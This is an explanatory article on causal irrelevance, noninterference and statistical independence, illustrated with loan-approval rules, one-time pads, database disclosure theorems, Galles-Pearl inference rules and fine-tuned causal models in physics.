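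Without freshness, the group entry can affect the output of the program that approves an application if a coin flip, 0 or 1, matches that entry. Suppose a programmer replaces the coin flip with a number R calculated from the applicant's file, and R is 1 for high scores and 0 for all others. Under do(X=1), the program approves the applicants with high scores, who are 3/8 of the lender's applicants. Under do(X=0), it approves the other 5/8. The decision formula is the same, but the group entry now has an effect because R depends on the score.

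This example also shows why "every background" has to mean every background in which R is fresh. The one-time pad would fail in a background where the key is certain to be 0. Requiring irrelevance in literally every background would be the same as requiring deterministic irrelevance.

The name "one-time pad" is a warning against using a key twice. Suppose a sender encrypts two one-digit messages, X1 and X2, with the same key:

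- O1 := X1 xor R
- O2 := X2 xor R

Each message is irrelevant to its own output. But anyone who sees both outputs can xor them, which cancels the key and leaves X1 xor X2. This reveals whether the two messages are the same, so X2 affects the pair of outputs. For example, if we set X1 to 0, the pair is 00 or 11 when X2 is 0, and 01 or 10 when X2 is 1.

This effect can also disappear in a particular background. If X1 is a fair coin flip, independent of the key, then all four pairs have probability 1/4 whatever X2 is, and X2 is irrelevant to the pair. Real messages are seldom like coin flips. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that X1 is 0 and then sees that O1 is 1. The observer can now be 90% sure that the key is 1, so for this observer the key is no longer fresh when the sender encrypts the second message. The probability that O2 is 1, for this observer, is 0.9 under do(X2=0) and 0.1 under do(X2=1).

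### No effect, active effects and dormant effects

The division into active and dormant effects comes from Park, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023), in *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality*. They do not start from equations. Their model consists of the probabilities that hold when nobody intervenes, together with the probabilities that result from setting any group of variables to any values. The effect of X on an event falls under one of three headings:

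- **No effect:** whatever other variables we set, and to whatever values, also setting X never changes the event's probability.
- **Active effect:** setting X alone to some value gives the event a different probability from the one it has when nobody intervenes.
- **Dormant effect:** setting X alone never changes the event's probability, but setting X does change it when we also set certain other variables.

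An active effect is defined by comparing an intervention with no intervention, whereas Pearl's definition of irrelevance compares one intervention with another, so an input can be causally irrelevant and still have an active effect. Under the reversed rule, the lender approves 3/8 of applicants whether it sets every group entry to 0 or to 1, so the entry is causally irrelevant. But it approves half of them when nobody intervenes, so the entry has an active effect on approval. The effect would be dormant if both groups had the same shares of high, middle and low scores, because the rule would then approve 3/8 of applicants with or without an intervention.

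There is no conflict in the other direction. If X has no active effect on an event, setting X to any value doesn't change the event's probability, so the probability is the same for every value. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* adds that if we then choose X at random, with any probabilities, X and the event will be statistically independent. If the group entry has only a dormant effect, the lender could assign entries by lottery and still see no sign of that effect in the approval rates.

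The same paper applies the definition to single values of X. In its example, a traveller has a 0.625% chance of having to pay 1,000 Swiss francs for an accident. The chance falls to 0 if someone makes the traveller buy insurance and rises to 1.5% if someone stops the traveller from buying it, so both buying and not buying have an active effect. In a town where every applicant belongs to group 0 and all the forms are accurate, setting the group entry to 0 would change nothing, so under the lower-cutoff rule only the value 1 could have an active effect.

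A drawback of comparing a value with what happens without intervention is that the result depends on how common the other values are. Hitchcock describes a related problem for theories that compare a cause with its absence. In his example, the chance of recovery from a disease is 0.2 with a placebo, 0.4 with a moderate dose of a drug and 0.9 with a strong dose. If placebos and strong doses are equally common, patients who do not get a moderate dose have an average chance of 0.55, so the moderate dose seems to prevent recovery. If there were more than five placebos for every two strong doses, the moderate dose would seem to help. Pearl's definition avoids this dependence by comparing the values with one another in pairs.

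Park and colleagues prove that some intervention can always make a dormant effect active. For a single input, this means setting some of the other variables. Setting the one-time pad's key to 0 makes the output copy the message, and setting every score to high exposes the reversed rule. They also prove that if X has no effect at all, setting other variables can't create one. In their framework, an intervention can give a variable a new distribution, so moving the lender's program to a town with different scores counts as an intervention on the score. An input with no effect therefore still has none after such a move, just as noninterference still holds, but a dormant effect may become active.

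*Counterfactual Spaces* gives an example with three variables, each 0 or 1, in which a dormant effect becomes no effect when the model leaves one variable out. The third variable has a 1/2 chance of being 0, and setting only the first doesn't change that. Setting the second to 0 lowers the chance to 1/4, and setting both the first and the second to 0 lowers it to 1/8. The first variable therefore has a dormant effect on the third. If the model leaves out the second variable, no available intervention can reveal this effect, so the first variable has no effect on the third in that model.

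The one-time pad behaves the same way. The message has a dormant effect on the output if the model includes the key as a variable, and no effect if it doesn't. The smaller model is suitable for analysing an eavesdropper who has no access to the key, but an eavesdropper who might steal the key or see it reused calls for the larger one. By contrast, adding or removing other variables can't make an active effect disappear, as long as the model contains the input and the output.

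## How causal irrelevance differs from statistical independence

An auditor who has only the lender's records can't change the entries on anyone's form, but can compare how often the lender approves applicants from each group. If the rates are equal, the decision is statistically independent of the group. In general, the output O is statistically independent of the input X for a background B if

Pr[O=o | X=x1, B] = Pr[O=o | X=x2, B]

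for every output o and for all values x1 and x2 of X that have a probability above zero. Datta and colleagues call this property associative independence, and researchers who study fairness in algorithms often call it demographic parity or group parity. The equation looks like the one for causal irrelevance, but it conditions on X instead of intervening.

Statistical independence considers only input values that occur in the population, so it can miss the effect of a value that never occurs. In *SoK*, a later version of their paper on differential privacy, Tschantz, Sen and Datta describe a program whose single input, X, can be 0, 1 or 2, in a population where nobody has the value 2. If X is 0 or 1, the program outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. If X is 2, it always outputs 0. The output is independent of X in this population, but X is not causally irrelevant, because the probability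 of outputting 0 is one half under do(X=0) and 1 under do(X=2).

Independence also works in the other direction. By Bayes' rule, which reverses conditional probabilities, the output is independent of X exactly when

Pr[X=x | O=o, B] = Pr[X=x | B]

for every value x and every output o that occurs. If the lender's approval rates are equal, then, learning the decision tells an observer nothing about the applicant's group. Reversing causal irrelevance in this way would produce a useless test. Forcing the program's output to be "approve" never changes what somebody wrote on the form, so every program would pass.

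### Neither property implies the other

The group-blind rule approves 200 of the 400 applicants in group 0 and 100 of the 400 in group 1. The approval rates are 1/2 and 1/4, so the decision is not statistically independent of the group, although the group entry is causally irrelevant. Of the 300 approved applicants, 200 are in group 0, so learning that an applicant was approved raises the probability that they are in group 0 from 1/2 to 2/3. This is because the decision depends on the scores, which are distributed differently in the two groups.

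Under the lower-cutoff rule, by contrast, the decision is independent of the group even though the group entry has an effect. The rule approves the 200 high scorers in group 0, and the 100 high scorers and 100 middle scorers in group 1, so the approval rate is 1/2 in both groups. It equalizes the rates by approving middle scorers only if their entry is 1.

The reversed rule also approves half of each group, and the group entry is causally irrelevant in this pool, yet the rule fails noninterference.

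| Rule | Approval rates in groups 0 and 1 | Approval rates under do(X=0) and do(X=1) | Independence | Causal irrelevance | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 1/2, 1/4 | 3/8, 3/8 | no | yes | yes |
| Lower-cutoff | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/8, 5/8 | yes | no | no |
| Reversed | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/8, 3/8 | yes | yes | no |

Rules like the reversed one need not look absurd. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Teuber and Beckert, 2023) describes a program that decides loan applications using the applicant's gender and the amount requested. Amounts run from 1 to 10 and are equally common. The program grants one gender only loans of up to 5 and the other only larger loans. Half of each gender gets a loan, so approval rates are the same for both, but changing the gender on any application would reverse the decision.

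A rule can have all three properties, but in the lender's pool, requiring all three rules out most sensible policies. The lender can approve or refuse each of the three scores, so there are eight ways to decide by score alone. All eight satisfy noninterference, but only four give the groups equal approval rates: approving everyone, approving nobody, approving only middle scores, and approving everyone except those with middle scores. A lender that wants to approve applicants above a cutoff and refuse the rest, without approving or refusing everyone, therefore has to give up either noninterference or equal rates.

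### Whose scores the average uses

Both probabilities are averages over the other inputs, and they differ only in the weights. Conditioning on X=x weights each score by its share in group x:

Pr[O=o | X=x, B] = the sum, over every score a, of Pr[A=a | X=x, B] × Pr[s(x, a)=o]

The formula for do(X=x) uses each score's share of the whole pool, Pr[A=a | B], instead.

The gap between the two groups' approval rates therefore reflects both what the program does and how the applicants differ. Entering a 0 on every form would separate the two effects. Under the lower-cutoff rule, this would reduce group 1's approval rate from 1/2 to 1/4, so its members' own entries raise their rate by 1/4. Group 1's rate would then be 1/4 lower than group 0's, because fewer of its members have high scores. These two differences cancel, so an auditor who compares only the actual approval rates finds no gap.

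An input can predict the output perfectly without affecting it. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for a model in which a common cause U determines both X and Y, while X does not affect Y. If U is 1 with probability p, and X and Y both copy it, then Pr[Y=1 | X=1] is 1 but Pr[Y=1 | do(X=1)] is p. A lender's program could produce the same pattern by deciding on address. Suppose group 1 lives entirely in the north of a town and group 0 entirely in the south, and the program approves only northerners, all of them, without reading the group field. It approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. If half the applicants live in the north, the program would still approve half of them if every group entry were changed to 1.

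An auditor can remove the influence of differing scores by comparing only people with the same score. Once X and A are both fixed, the output is s(x, a) whether the auditor observed their values or somebody set them. Tschantz and colleagues use this fact, which they take from Pearl, for databases in which every entry is fixed. Among applicants with middle scores, the lower-cutoff rule approves none of the 100 in group 0 and all 100 in group 1. Among those with high scores, the reversed rule approves all 200 in group 0 and none of the 100 in group 1. The method requires records of every input the program uses, and applicants from both groups at each score. The second requirement becomes hard to meet when a form has many questions.

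### When the two properties coincide

If scores had the same distribution in both groups, the two sets of weights would be the same, and so would the two probabilities. Datta and colleagues prove this as a lemma. Suppose X is independent of A in the background B, and the value x has a probability above zero. Then the probability of any output o is the same whether we condition on X=x or set X to x. Their proof changes the first probability into the second in four steps:

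| Expression | Why it equals the one above |
|---|---|
| Pr[O=o \| X=x, B] | (starting point) |
| Pr[s(x, A)=o \| X=x, B] | The output is s(X, A), and X equals x in all these cases. |
| Pr[s(x, A)=o \| B] | Learning X does not change the probabilities of A. |
| Pr[s(x, A)=o \| do(X=x), B] | Replacing the equation for X does not change A. |
| Pr[O=o \| do(X=x), B] | Under the intervention, the output is s(x, A). |

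Only the second step uses the independence of X and A. For the lender, this step would give a wrong result, because it would replace one group's scores with those of the whole pool, and the groups' scores differ. The third step assumes that the probabilities of the background variables do not depend on which equations are in force.

Their theorem is that if X is independent of A and every value of X occurs, the output is statistically independent of X exactly when X is causally irrelevant to it. This follows from the lemma, because the conditional probability equals the interventional one at each value of X, so the conditional probabilities are all the same exactly when the interventional ones are. The same reasoning applies to a program that uses random numbers, provided they are fresh.

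Suppose the lender had another pool of 800 applicants in which each group had 150 high, 100 middle and 150 low scores. The group-blind rule would approve 3/8 of each group. The lower-cutoff rule would approve 3/8 of group 0 and 5/8 of group 1, so an auditor could find its effect by comparing the rates. The reversed rule would approve 3/8 of each group, and the auditor would still miss it, because its group entry is causally irrelevant in this pool too. The theorem connects independence with irrelevance for one background, and irrelevance for one background is weaker than noninterference.

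The group-blind and lower-cutoff rules show that the theorem fails without its first condition, and the program with the unused input 2 shows that it fails without its second. But a rule can have both properties even when the conditions aren't met. In the lender's original pool, the reversed rule has both properties although the group entry and the score are dependent.

Teuber and Beckert prove the related result that noninterference guarantees equal rates when the group is independent of the other inputs. This follows from the theorem, because noninterference implies causal irrelevance in every background. *cc-Shapley* (2026), a paper on measuring how much each input contributes to a prediction, has a more general lemma about when observation can replace intervention. One sufficient condition is that the output does not affect the inputs and no outside variable affects both an input and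 the output. Family wealth could be such a variable if it influenced both people's group and their credit scores.

### What randomising does

An experimenter can create the independence that the theorem needs by choosing X at random. In the lender's model, this means replacing the equation X := G with a coin flip that fills in the group field. The coin flip is unrelated to anyone's score, so X is independent of A, and both values of X occur. Comparing the approval rates of forms marked 0 and forms marked 1 then shows the effect of the entry.

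In the example of Ada and her son Byron, Tschantz and colleagues imagine a scientist who flips a coin to decide whether Byron has the genetic disease. After the flip, his status no longer gives any information about hers.

Randomising the entry does not make the decision independent of the person's actual group. The group-blind rule would still approve 1/2 of the people who are actually in group 0 and 1/4 of those in group 1. Conditioning on the entry gives the same result as conditioning on the actual group when the forms are accurate, but an experimenter who randomises the entries has to choose which one to condition on.

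### Independence in every background

A useful program can satisfy noninterference, which gives causal irrelevance in every background, but no useful program has statistical independence in every background. Suppose a deterministic program does not give everyone the same output, and X has at least two possible values. Then there are two applicants with different values of X who get different outputs. (If two applicants with the same X get different outputs, any applicant with another value of X must get a different output from at least one of them.) In a population made up half of copies of the first applicant and half of copies of the second, the output reveals X exactly. For the group-blind rule, one such population is a town where everyone in group 0 has a high score and everyone in group 1 has a low one.

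This argument needs an artificial population. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, obtained a more troubling result by changing only what the observer knows. They were responding to a goal set by the statistician Tore Dalenius in 1977, that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they could not learn without it. Dalenius had already called eliminating all such disclosures "not operationally feasible", according to Tschantz and colleagues. Dwork and Naor proved that eliminating them is impossible in general if the database is to be useful.

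Dwork and Naor explain the idea with a parable. Suppose a person's exact height is private, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. An observer knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The observer learns little about her height from this until the database publishes the Lithuanian average, and can then work it out exactly. They point out that this can happen even if Terry Gross is not in the database. In that case, the program has no entry for her, so she could not have prevented the disclosure by withholding or changing her data. For this observer, the output still depends statistically on her height.

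### Hiding a secret in useful answers

Dwork and Naor use the one-time pad to turn the parable into a theorem. Suppose a database will publish answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, and an observer can't predict them. Someone who already knows the data converts the answers into a string of digits that looks random to the observer, and uses it as a key to encrypt a secret about one person. The observer receives the encrypted secret before the answers are published, when it is almost useless on its own. Once the database publishes the answers, the observer can reconstruct the key and decrypt the secret.

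For example, let W be 1 if more than half of a lender's applicants have high scores and 0 otherwise. An observer considers both values of W equally likely, whichever group, 0 or 1, a particular applicant is in. The observer then reads a note saying that W xor the applicant's group is 1. The observer learns nothing about the group from this, because the applicant is in group 0 if W is 1 and in group 1 if W is 0. The lender later publishes a report showing that 300 of its 800 applicants have high scores. W is therefore 0, so the applicant must be in group 1.

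In the simplest version of the theorem, where the observer learns all the answers exactly, access to the database raises the chance of discovering a secret by at least

1 − (γ + μ + δ + 2^−ℓ).

The secret is ℓ bits long, and γ is the largest probability that the data contain no secret of that length. The term μ is an upper limit on the chance of discovering a secret from the database without background knowledge, and δ measures how far the key is from perfectly random. If μ and the other terms are small, the increase is close to 1.

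Adding noise to the answers does not necessarily prevent the attack. Dwork and Naor also prove a version of their result for answers that are only approximately right, using a method of making keys that tolerates a limited number of errors. Limits on computing power do not reliably protect a database either, because the rest of the attack is easy to compute if a secret is easy to find in the data. Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself", because a database that publishes nothing, or only random digits, is safe from the attack.

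### A simpler proof for both readings

Datta and colleagues prove a narrower result with much simpler background knowledge. Because it uses only ordinary conditioning, it works whether the background describes an observer's knowledge or a population. Let F be a fact that may or may not be true of a person, such as membership of group 0. The proof assumes that

- F is true of some people in the background and false of others,
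- the program is informative, meaning that no output is certain in advance, and
- no output settles F by itself, so the people who get any given output include some with F and some without.

For any output o that occurs, we can select only the people who have F or did not get o. This group includes everyone with F. It also includes some people without F, because the program gives somebody a different output, and by the last assumption some of the people with that output lack F. But everyone in the group who got o has F, since the selection removed everyone who got o but lacked F. F is therefore uncertain in the group as a whole, but certain among those who got o.

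The last assumption prevents the background knowledge from revealing F before the observer sees the output. In an example from Datta and colleagues, a program takes 0, 1 or 2 and reports whether the number is positive, and F is the fact that the number is even. An observer who knows "the output is not 'positive', or the number is even" can already tell that the number is even, because the only input that isn't positive is 0. The output adds nothing about F, so this choice of background knowledge fails. But even without this background knowledge, the program discloses F whenever the input is 0, because the output "not positive" shows that the number is even. Whether or not the last assumption holds, an informative program has some background in which an output reveals F.

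For the group-blind rule, let F be membership of group 0 and o be approval. All 400 applicants in group 0 stay, including the 200 the lender approves. In group 1, the 300 the lender refuses stay, and the 100 it approves drop out. Among the remaining 700 applicants, the approval rate is 1/2 in group 0 and zero in group 1.

The group entry is still causally irrelevant for these 700. The lender approves the same 200 of them whether it sets every entry to 0 or to 1, because only 200 have high scores. Since the rule is deterministic, "in group 0 or refused" means the same as "in group 0 or without a high score", so it describes the applicants and not the program's behaviour. With a randomised program, the same selection would also favour some random draws over others, so they would no longer be fresh.

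The selection can also create dependence where there was none. In the pool where both groups have 150 high scores, the group-blind rule approves 3/8 of each group. If we again keep everyone in group 0 but only the people the lender refuses in group 1, the approval rate stays at 3/8 in group 0 but falls to zero in group 1.

On the knowledge reading, the restriction is a piece of information about one applicant, such as "this person is in group 0, or the lender refused them". In the lender's original pool, an observer who knows this gives the person a 4/7 chance of being in group 0, only slightly above the 1/2 for the pool as a whole. If the observer then learns that the lender approved the application, the chance rises to 1. On its own, the information reveals a little about the person's group, whereas Dwork and Naor's encrypted secret reveals almost nothing.

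On the population reading, Datta and colleagues apply the result to hiring. Suppose a system hires some but not all of the men who apply, and some but not all of the women. All the men and the rejected women together form a subpopulation with both sexes, but everyone hired from it is a man. An employer can be required to hire men and women at equal rates from the whole pool of applicants, but no informative system can do so in every subpopulation.

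Selecting people partly by group can also mislead researchers. Teuber and Beckert originally claimed that a program would approve each group at the same rate within a category if it never treated two people in that category differently because of group alone. They assumed that group was independent of the other input but allowed the category to depend on both. Marco Favier found a counterexample with groups A and B and another input that is true or false. One category contains members of A with "true" and members of B with "false", and the other contains everyone else. The program approves all of A and none of B. Within each category, people from different groups also differ in the other input, so the program never treats two of them differently because of group alone. In a correction, Teuber and Beckert withdrew the claim and explained that their proof had ignored how selecting a category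 changes the distribution of the inputs.

### Are these backgrounds too contrived?

An obvious objection is that nobody would study "men and the women we didn't hire" as a group, and that few observers know exactly the right fact about Terry Gross. Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived", but reply that any discussion of limiting disclosure must still say what the observer might already know. Datta and colleagues argue similarly that, since no informative system can have equal rates in every subpopulation, anyone who demands equal rates has to say which subpopulations count. They add that the adversary in the original theorem wasn't realistic either, but the result still led researchers to stop looking for a method that would prevent disclosure in every case.

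This reply works against a demand for independence in every background, but not against weaker demands. A regulator can still require equal approval rates for men and women in each region, and a statistical agency can still protect people against observers who know only what is in the census. The theorem doesn't show that such requirements are impossible to meet. It also gives no reason to think a program is unfair or leaky when it fails in a specially selected group, because the group-blind rule fails there too.

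Datta and colleagues also argue that an ordinary description may pick out part of a contrived subpopulation. For example, if an employer hires no black women, all of its black applicants belong to the subpopulation made up of all men and the rejected women. The employer could be discriminating against black women in particular, even if it hires other women and black men. Datta and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that one could always find a simple description of this kind with enough information about each applicant.

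They acknowledge that such patterns can also arise by chance, and suggest that this becomes more plausible as the description becomes more elaborate. For example, a system might hire no women over 40 from Spain just because few of them applied. The lender's group-blind rule refuses three quarters of group 1, so if three members of that group apply from the same village, and their scores are typical of the group, it will refuse all three about 42% of the time.

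## Rules of inference for statements of irrelevance

Galles and Pearl studied rules of inference for two versions of irrelevance. The deterministic version requires the outcome to stay the same in every state of the background, while the probabilistic version requires only its probabilities to stay the same. Suppose an auditor knows that the group entry does not change an applicant's risk rating, and that it does not change the decision once the rating is fixed. The inference that the entry does not affect the decision is valid for deterministic irrelevance but can fail badly for probabilistic irrelevance.

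### Rules for the deterministic version

Write Y[x, z](u) for the value of Y in background state u after we set X to x and Z to z. In Bonet's definition, X is irrelevant to Y given Z, written X ↛ Y | Z, if

Y[x, z, w](u) = Y[x′, z, w](u)

for every set W of the remaining variables, all values x, x′, z and w, and every state u. Each capital letter can stand for several variables, and ZW means the variables in Z together with those in W. W can be empty, in which case we fix only Z. It can also contain all the remaining variables, in which case the equation tests whether Y responds to X directly.

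Five rules hold for this version:

- **Strong union:** if X ↛ Y | Z, then X ↛ Y | ZW. Fixing more variables never makes an irrelevant X relevant.
- **Left decomposition:** if XW ↛ Y | Z, then X ↛ Y | Z. If no joint change to X and W affects Y, changing X alone does not affect it either.
- **Weak right decomposition:** if X ↛ YW | Z and X ↛ Y | ZW, then X ↛ Y | Z. If X does not affect the pair Y and W, and does not affect Y while we fix W, then X is irrelevant to Y.
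- **Left intersection:** if X ↛ Y | ZW and W ↛ Y | ZX, then XW ↛ Y | Z. If neither X nor W affects Y while we fix the other, changing both does not affect Y.
- **Right intersection:** if X ↛ Y | ZW and X ↛ W | ZY, then X ↛ YW | Z. If X does not affect Y while we fix W, or W while we fix Y, it does not affect the pair.

Strong union follows directly from the definition, which already covers every way of fixing further variables. Weak right decomposition needs its second premise, though it may look redundant, because X ↛ YW alone doesn't imply X ↛ Y. Suppose the lender's program contains a test switch, W, which is always 0, and approves an application only if the switch and the group entry are both 1. Changing the entry, X, affects neither the switch nor the decision, Y, so X ↛ YW. But if somebody sets the switch to 1, the entry determines the decision. X ↛ Y is therefore false, because its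 definition covers every way of fixing the remaining variables, which here include W. The second premise excludes this case.

### Composition

Galles and Pearl proved four of the five rules. Weak right decomposition appeared in Pearl's book without a published proof, and Bonet supplied one using a property called composition. If setting X to x makes W equal to w in state u, then also setting W to w changes nothing:

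Y[x, w](u) = Y[x](u).

On the gas grill, setting the gas level to 3 produces a flame of 3 if somebody presses the igniter. If we also hold the flame at 3, the meat still comes out well done. In general, if W already equals w, the values that solved the equations before we set W to w still solve them afterwards. If the equations have only one solution, every variable must keep its value. Bonet assumes exactly one solution after every intervention, which is always true of models without loops.

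To prove weak right decomposition, take any state u, fix Z at z, and fix any other variables except W at v. Let w be the value that W takes when we set X to x.

1. By composition, Y[x, z, v] = Y[x, z, v, w].
2. X does not affect Y once we fix Z and W, so Y[x, z, v, w] = Y[x′, z, v, w].
3. X does not affect W, so W also equals w when we set X to x′. By composition again, Y[x′, z, v, w] = Y[x′, z, v].

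Y therefore has the same value under x and x′. If we also fix W, the second premise gives this result directly.

A quicker proof is possible because the first premise already covers Y as well as W. But Bonet's proof uses that premise only to show that X does not affect W, so it also establishes a more useful rule: if X ↛ W | Z and X ↛ Y | ZW, then X ↛ Y | Z. The auditor's inference is an instance of this rule, with the risk rating as W.

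### What survives for probabilities

Galles and Pearl found that the probabilistic version obeys only two trivial axioms unless we add an assumption. These are weak right decomposition and left intersection, from the five rules above. Under weak right decomposition, if X does not change the joint probabilities of Y and W, it can't change the probabilities of Y alone. Under left intersection, if neither X nor W changes the probabilities of Y while we fix the other, we can change both inputs one at a time without changing those probabilities.

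Strong union fails for the reversed rule. In the lender's pool, the group entry is irrelevant to the decision when the score is not fixed, but determines the decision once we fix the score at high or low. Right intersection fails for the program that prints one digit on the letter and another on the envelope. The group entry doesn't change the probabilities of either digit, whether or not we fix the other, but it does change the probabilities of the pair.

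For left decomposition, consider a program that scrambles the group entry with a fair coin flip R and then unscrambles it:

- W := X xor R
- O := W xor R

The two uses of R cancel, so O always equals X. If 1 means approval, the program approves exactly the people whose entry is 1. But if we set X and also set W to a value w, the output is w xor R, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. X and W are therefore jointly irrelevant to the decision, although X by itself determines it.

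The auditor's inference fails for the same program, which decides every application by group even though both of the auditor's premises are true of the probabilities. The code W is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the entry is, so the entry is irrelevant to the code. Once we fix the code, the entry is also irrelevant to the decision.

Bonet's proof doesn't carry over because it depends on composition. When we set X to 1, the code has no single value to hold fixed. We could replace it with a new coin flip that has the same probabilities, but the new flip would be unrelated to R, so the output would be random. Park and colleagues show that composition fails in general because replacing a variable with a random draw from its own distribution can break its connection with other variables.

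### Stability and paths

Assuming stability restores the missing rules. In Vashishtha and colleagues' restatement of Galles and Pearl's definition, an irrelevance is stable if it holds under every possible probability distribution over the model, and a model is stable if all its irrelevances are stable. The reversed rule has an unstable irrelevance, because it disappears if one applicant's score changes from low to high. The scrambling program also has an unstable irrelevance, which disappears if the coin is slightly biased.

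Galles and Pearl showed that, with stability, probabilistic irrelevance obeys the same rules as blocking, or intercepting, paths in a graph. The graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it. A directed path follows the arrows, and Z intercepts the paths from X to Y if every directed path from X to Y passes through Z. Paz, Pearl and Ur had already given axioms for interception and used them to characterise graphs in *A New Characterization of Graphs Based on Interception Relations* (1993).

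According to Vashishtha and colleagues, irrelevance in stable models satisfies six axioms, one of which is transitivity. If X ↛ Y | Z, then for any other single variable V, either X ↛ V | Z or V ↛ Y | Z. Put positively, if X affects V and V affects Y, then X affects Y. This is true of paths, since a path from X to V and a path from V to Y together lead from X to Y.

Deterministic irrelevance does not satisfy transitivity. Suppose the lender's program raises low scores to middle when the group entry is 1, and then approves only high scores. The group entry affects the adjusted score, and the adjusted score affects the decision, but the group entry never affects the decision because the program refuses both low and middle scores. This is true for any pool of applicants.

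In this example, the entry is irrelevant in every background, although a directed path leads from it to the decision. Stable irrelevance therefore matches the paths only if "every possible distribution" includes the distributions from other equations with the same arrows, such as a program that approves middle scores. If X is irrelevant to Y under all such equations, then either no directed path leads from X to Y or every such path is intercepted, because we could choose equations that copy X along any open path to Y.

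Vashishtha and colleagues used transitivity to train a small language model. Their examples paired causal links, such as X1 causing X2 and X2 causing X3, with a question, such as whether X1 causes X3. The correct answer was yes whenever the links formed a path from X1 to X3. They assumed stability, without which some of those answers would be wrong.

Stability is a reasonable assumption about a natural process but much less safe for a program, whose author may have deliberately made effects cancel out, as in the one-time pad. An auditor who assumes stability would infer from equal approval rates under do(X=0) and do(X=1) that the lender doesn't use the group entry, and would therefore pass the reversed rule, which does use it.

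### Deleting an intervention

Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting probabilities that involve interventions. The third gives a graphical test for when we can delete an intervention. Suppose we set Z to z and observe that W equals w. We want to know whether

Pr[Y=y | do(X=x, Z=z), W=w] = Pr[Y=y | do(Z=z), W=w].

The test has three steps:

1. Remove every arrow that points into Z.
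2. Remove every arrow that points into X, unless a directed path leads from X to W in the graph that remains. If X contains several variables, treat each of them separately.
3. Check whether Z and W block every remaining path between X and Y, including paths that run against the arrows.

If they do, the equation holds. A path is blocked if it passes through a variable in Z or W at which the arrows do not meet head to head. It is also blocked if two of its arrows meet head to head at a variable and neither that variable nor anything it affects is in Z or W. The graph must include any background variable that affects more than one of the other variables, since a path can run through it.

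The test is much simpler if we observe nothing. Step 2 removes all the arrows into X, so every path from X starts with an arrow out of X. If a later arrow points back along the path, two arrows meet head to head, which blocks the path. The only paths that can remain open are directed ones from X to Y that avoid Z. If there are none, we can delete do(X=x). The right side of the equation does not contain x, so the left side must be the same for every x, and X is irrelevant to Y given Z.

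The program that shortlists applicants shows how observing a variable differs from setting it. The program shortlists everyone who has savings or a group entry of 1, then approves the shortlisted applicants who have savings. If we set everyone's place on the shortlist, step 1 removes the arrows into it, and no path leads from the group entry to the decision. If we only observe who is on the shortlist, the arrows from the group entry and savings still meet there, and observing it opens the path from the group entry through savings to the decision. We therefore can't delete the intervention on the group entry, and the approval rate on the shortlist does depend on that entry.

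A missing path guarantees irrelevance because an intervention on X replaces only the equation for X. A variable that X can't reach keeps the same equation and the same inputs, so its value stays the same in every state of the background. Bonet likewise proves for his version that if X is relevant to Y given Z, some directed path from X to Y avoids Z.

A path in the graph does not guarantee an effect. A graph drawn from the program's code may include an arrow for a value that the program reads and then multiplies by zero. Bonet avoids this by drawing an arrow only when changing the variable can change the equation's result. But even these arrows can form a path without an effect, as in the program that adjusts scores. Effects on individual applicants can also cancel out, leaving the probabilities unchanged. We can use a graph to prove irrelevance, but to prove an effect we need the equations,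 an experiment, or an assumption such as stability.

### Causes that send no signal

Physicists have studied causal paths that produce no effect because relativity forbids signals faster than light. Vilasini and Colbeck (2021), in *A general framework for cyclic and fine-tuned causal models and their compatibility*, distinguish causing from signalling. One variable signals to another if intervening on the first changes the probabilities of the second. In a model without stability, which they call fine-tuned, a variable can be a cause without sending any signal. In one of their motivating examples, a perfect thermostat makes the furnace exactly offset the cooling from cold weather, so the weather affects the house by two routes without changing the indoor temperature.

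The framework has been applied to jamming, a hypothetical phenomenon in theories that go beyond quantum mechanics. In jamming, one experimenter's choice changes how the results of two distant experimenters are related, but not the probabilities of either result. As with the digits on the letter and envelope, nobody can detect the influence without bringing the two results together. If light from the first experimenter can always reach the meeting place in time, the influence may travel faster than light without allowing faster-than-light signalling. *The standard no-signalling constraints in Bell scenarios are neither sufficient nor necessary* (2023) points out that jamming always requires fine-tuning, so an analysis of it cannot assume stability.

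*Impossibility of superluminal signalling in Minkowski space-time does not rule out causal loops* (2022), the companion letter to Vilasini and Colbeck's paper, constructs a causal loop. A and C jointly affect B, and B affects the pair A and C, but no single variable signals to another. The loop fits into a space-time with one spatial dimension without any faster-than-light signals. This shows that such loops are mathematically possible, not that they exist. In *Characterizing Signalling*, Grothus and Vilasini (2024) conjecture that the ban on faster-than-light signals would exclude detectable loops in a space-time with more spatial dimensions.

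Some of these results also help find hidden causes. Grothus and Vilasini prove that if a set of variables affects another variable but no smaller part of the set does, the model must be fine-tuned. In *Compatibility of Cyclic Causal Structures with Spacetime in General Theories with Free Interventions*, Grothus (2022) shows that experiments that also hold other variables fixed can reveal the whole causal structure of a fine-tuned model if all of its variables are observed. In the scrambling program, the coin flip is the unobserved variable. An auditor who could hold it fixed would see the code change with the group entry.

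### Comparison with conditional independence

X is conditionally independent of Y given Z if, once we know Z, learning X does not change the probabilities of Y. Its rules, known as the graphoid axioms, differ from those for deterministic irrelevance in four main ways:

| Inference | Deterministic irrelevance | Conditional independence |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange X and Y (symmetry) | not valid | valid |
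| Add any variable to Z (strong union) | valid | not valid |
| Go from the pair YW to Y alone | valid if X is also irrelevant to Y given ZW | valid |
| Intersection | valid | valid if every combination of values can occur |

The most important difference between irrelevance and independence is that only independence is symmetric. Irrelevance has a direction, as with the thermometer and the sun, so it needs separate rules for its left and right sides, while independence needs only one rule for both.

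Strong union fails for independence because learning a further fact can make two independent variables dependent. Two coin flips are independent, but once we know whether they match, either result determines the other. Independence satisfies only a weaker rule, weak union: if X is independent of the pair Y and W, then X is independent of Y once we know W.

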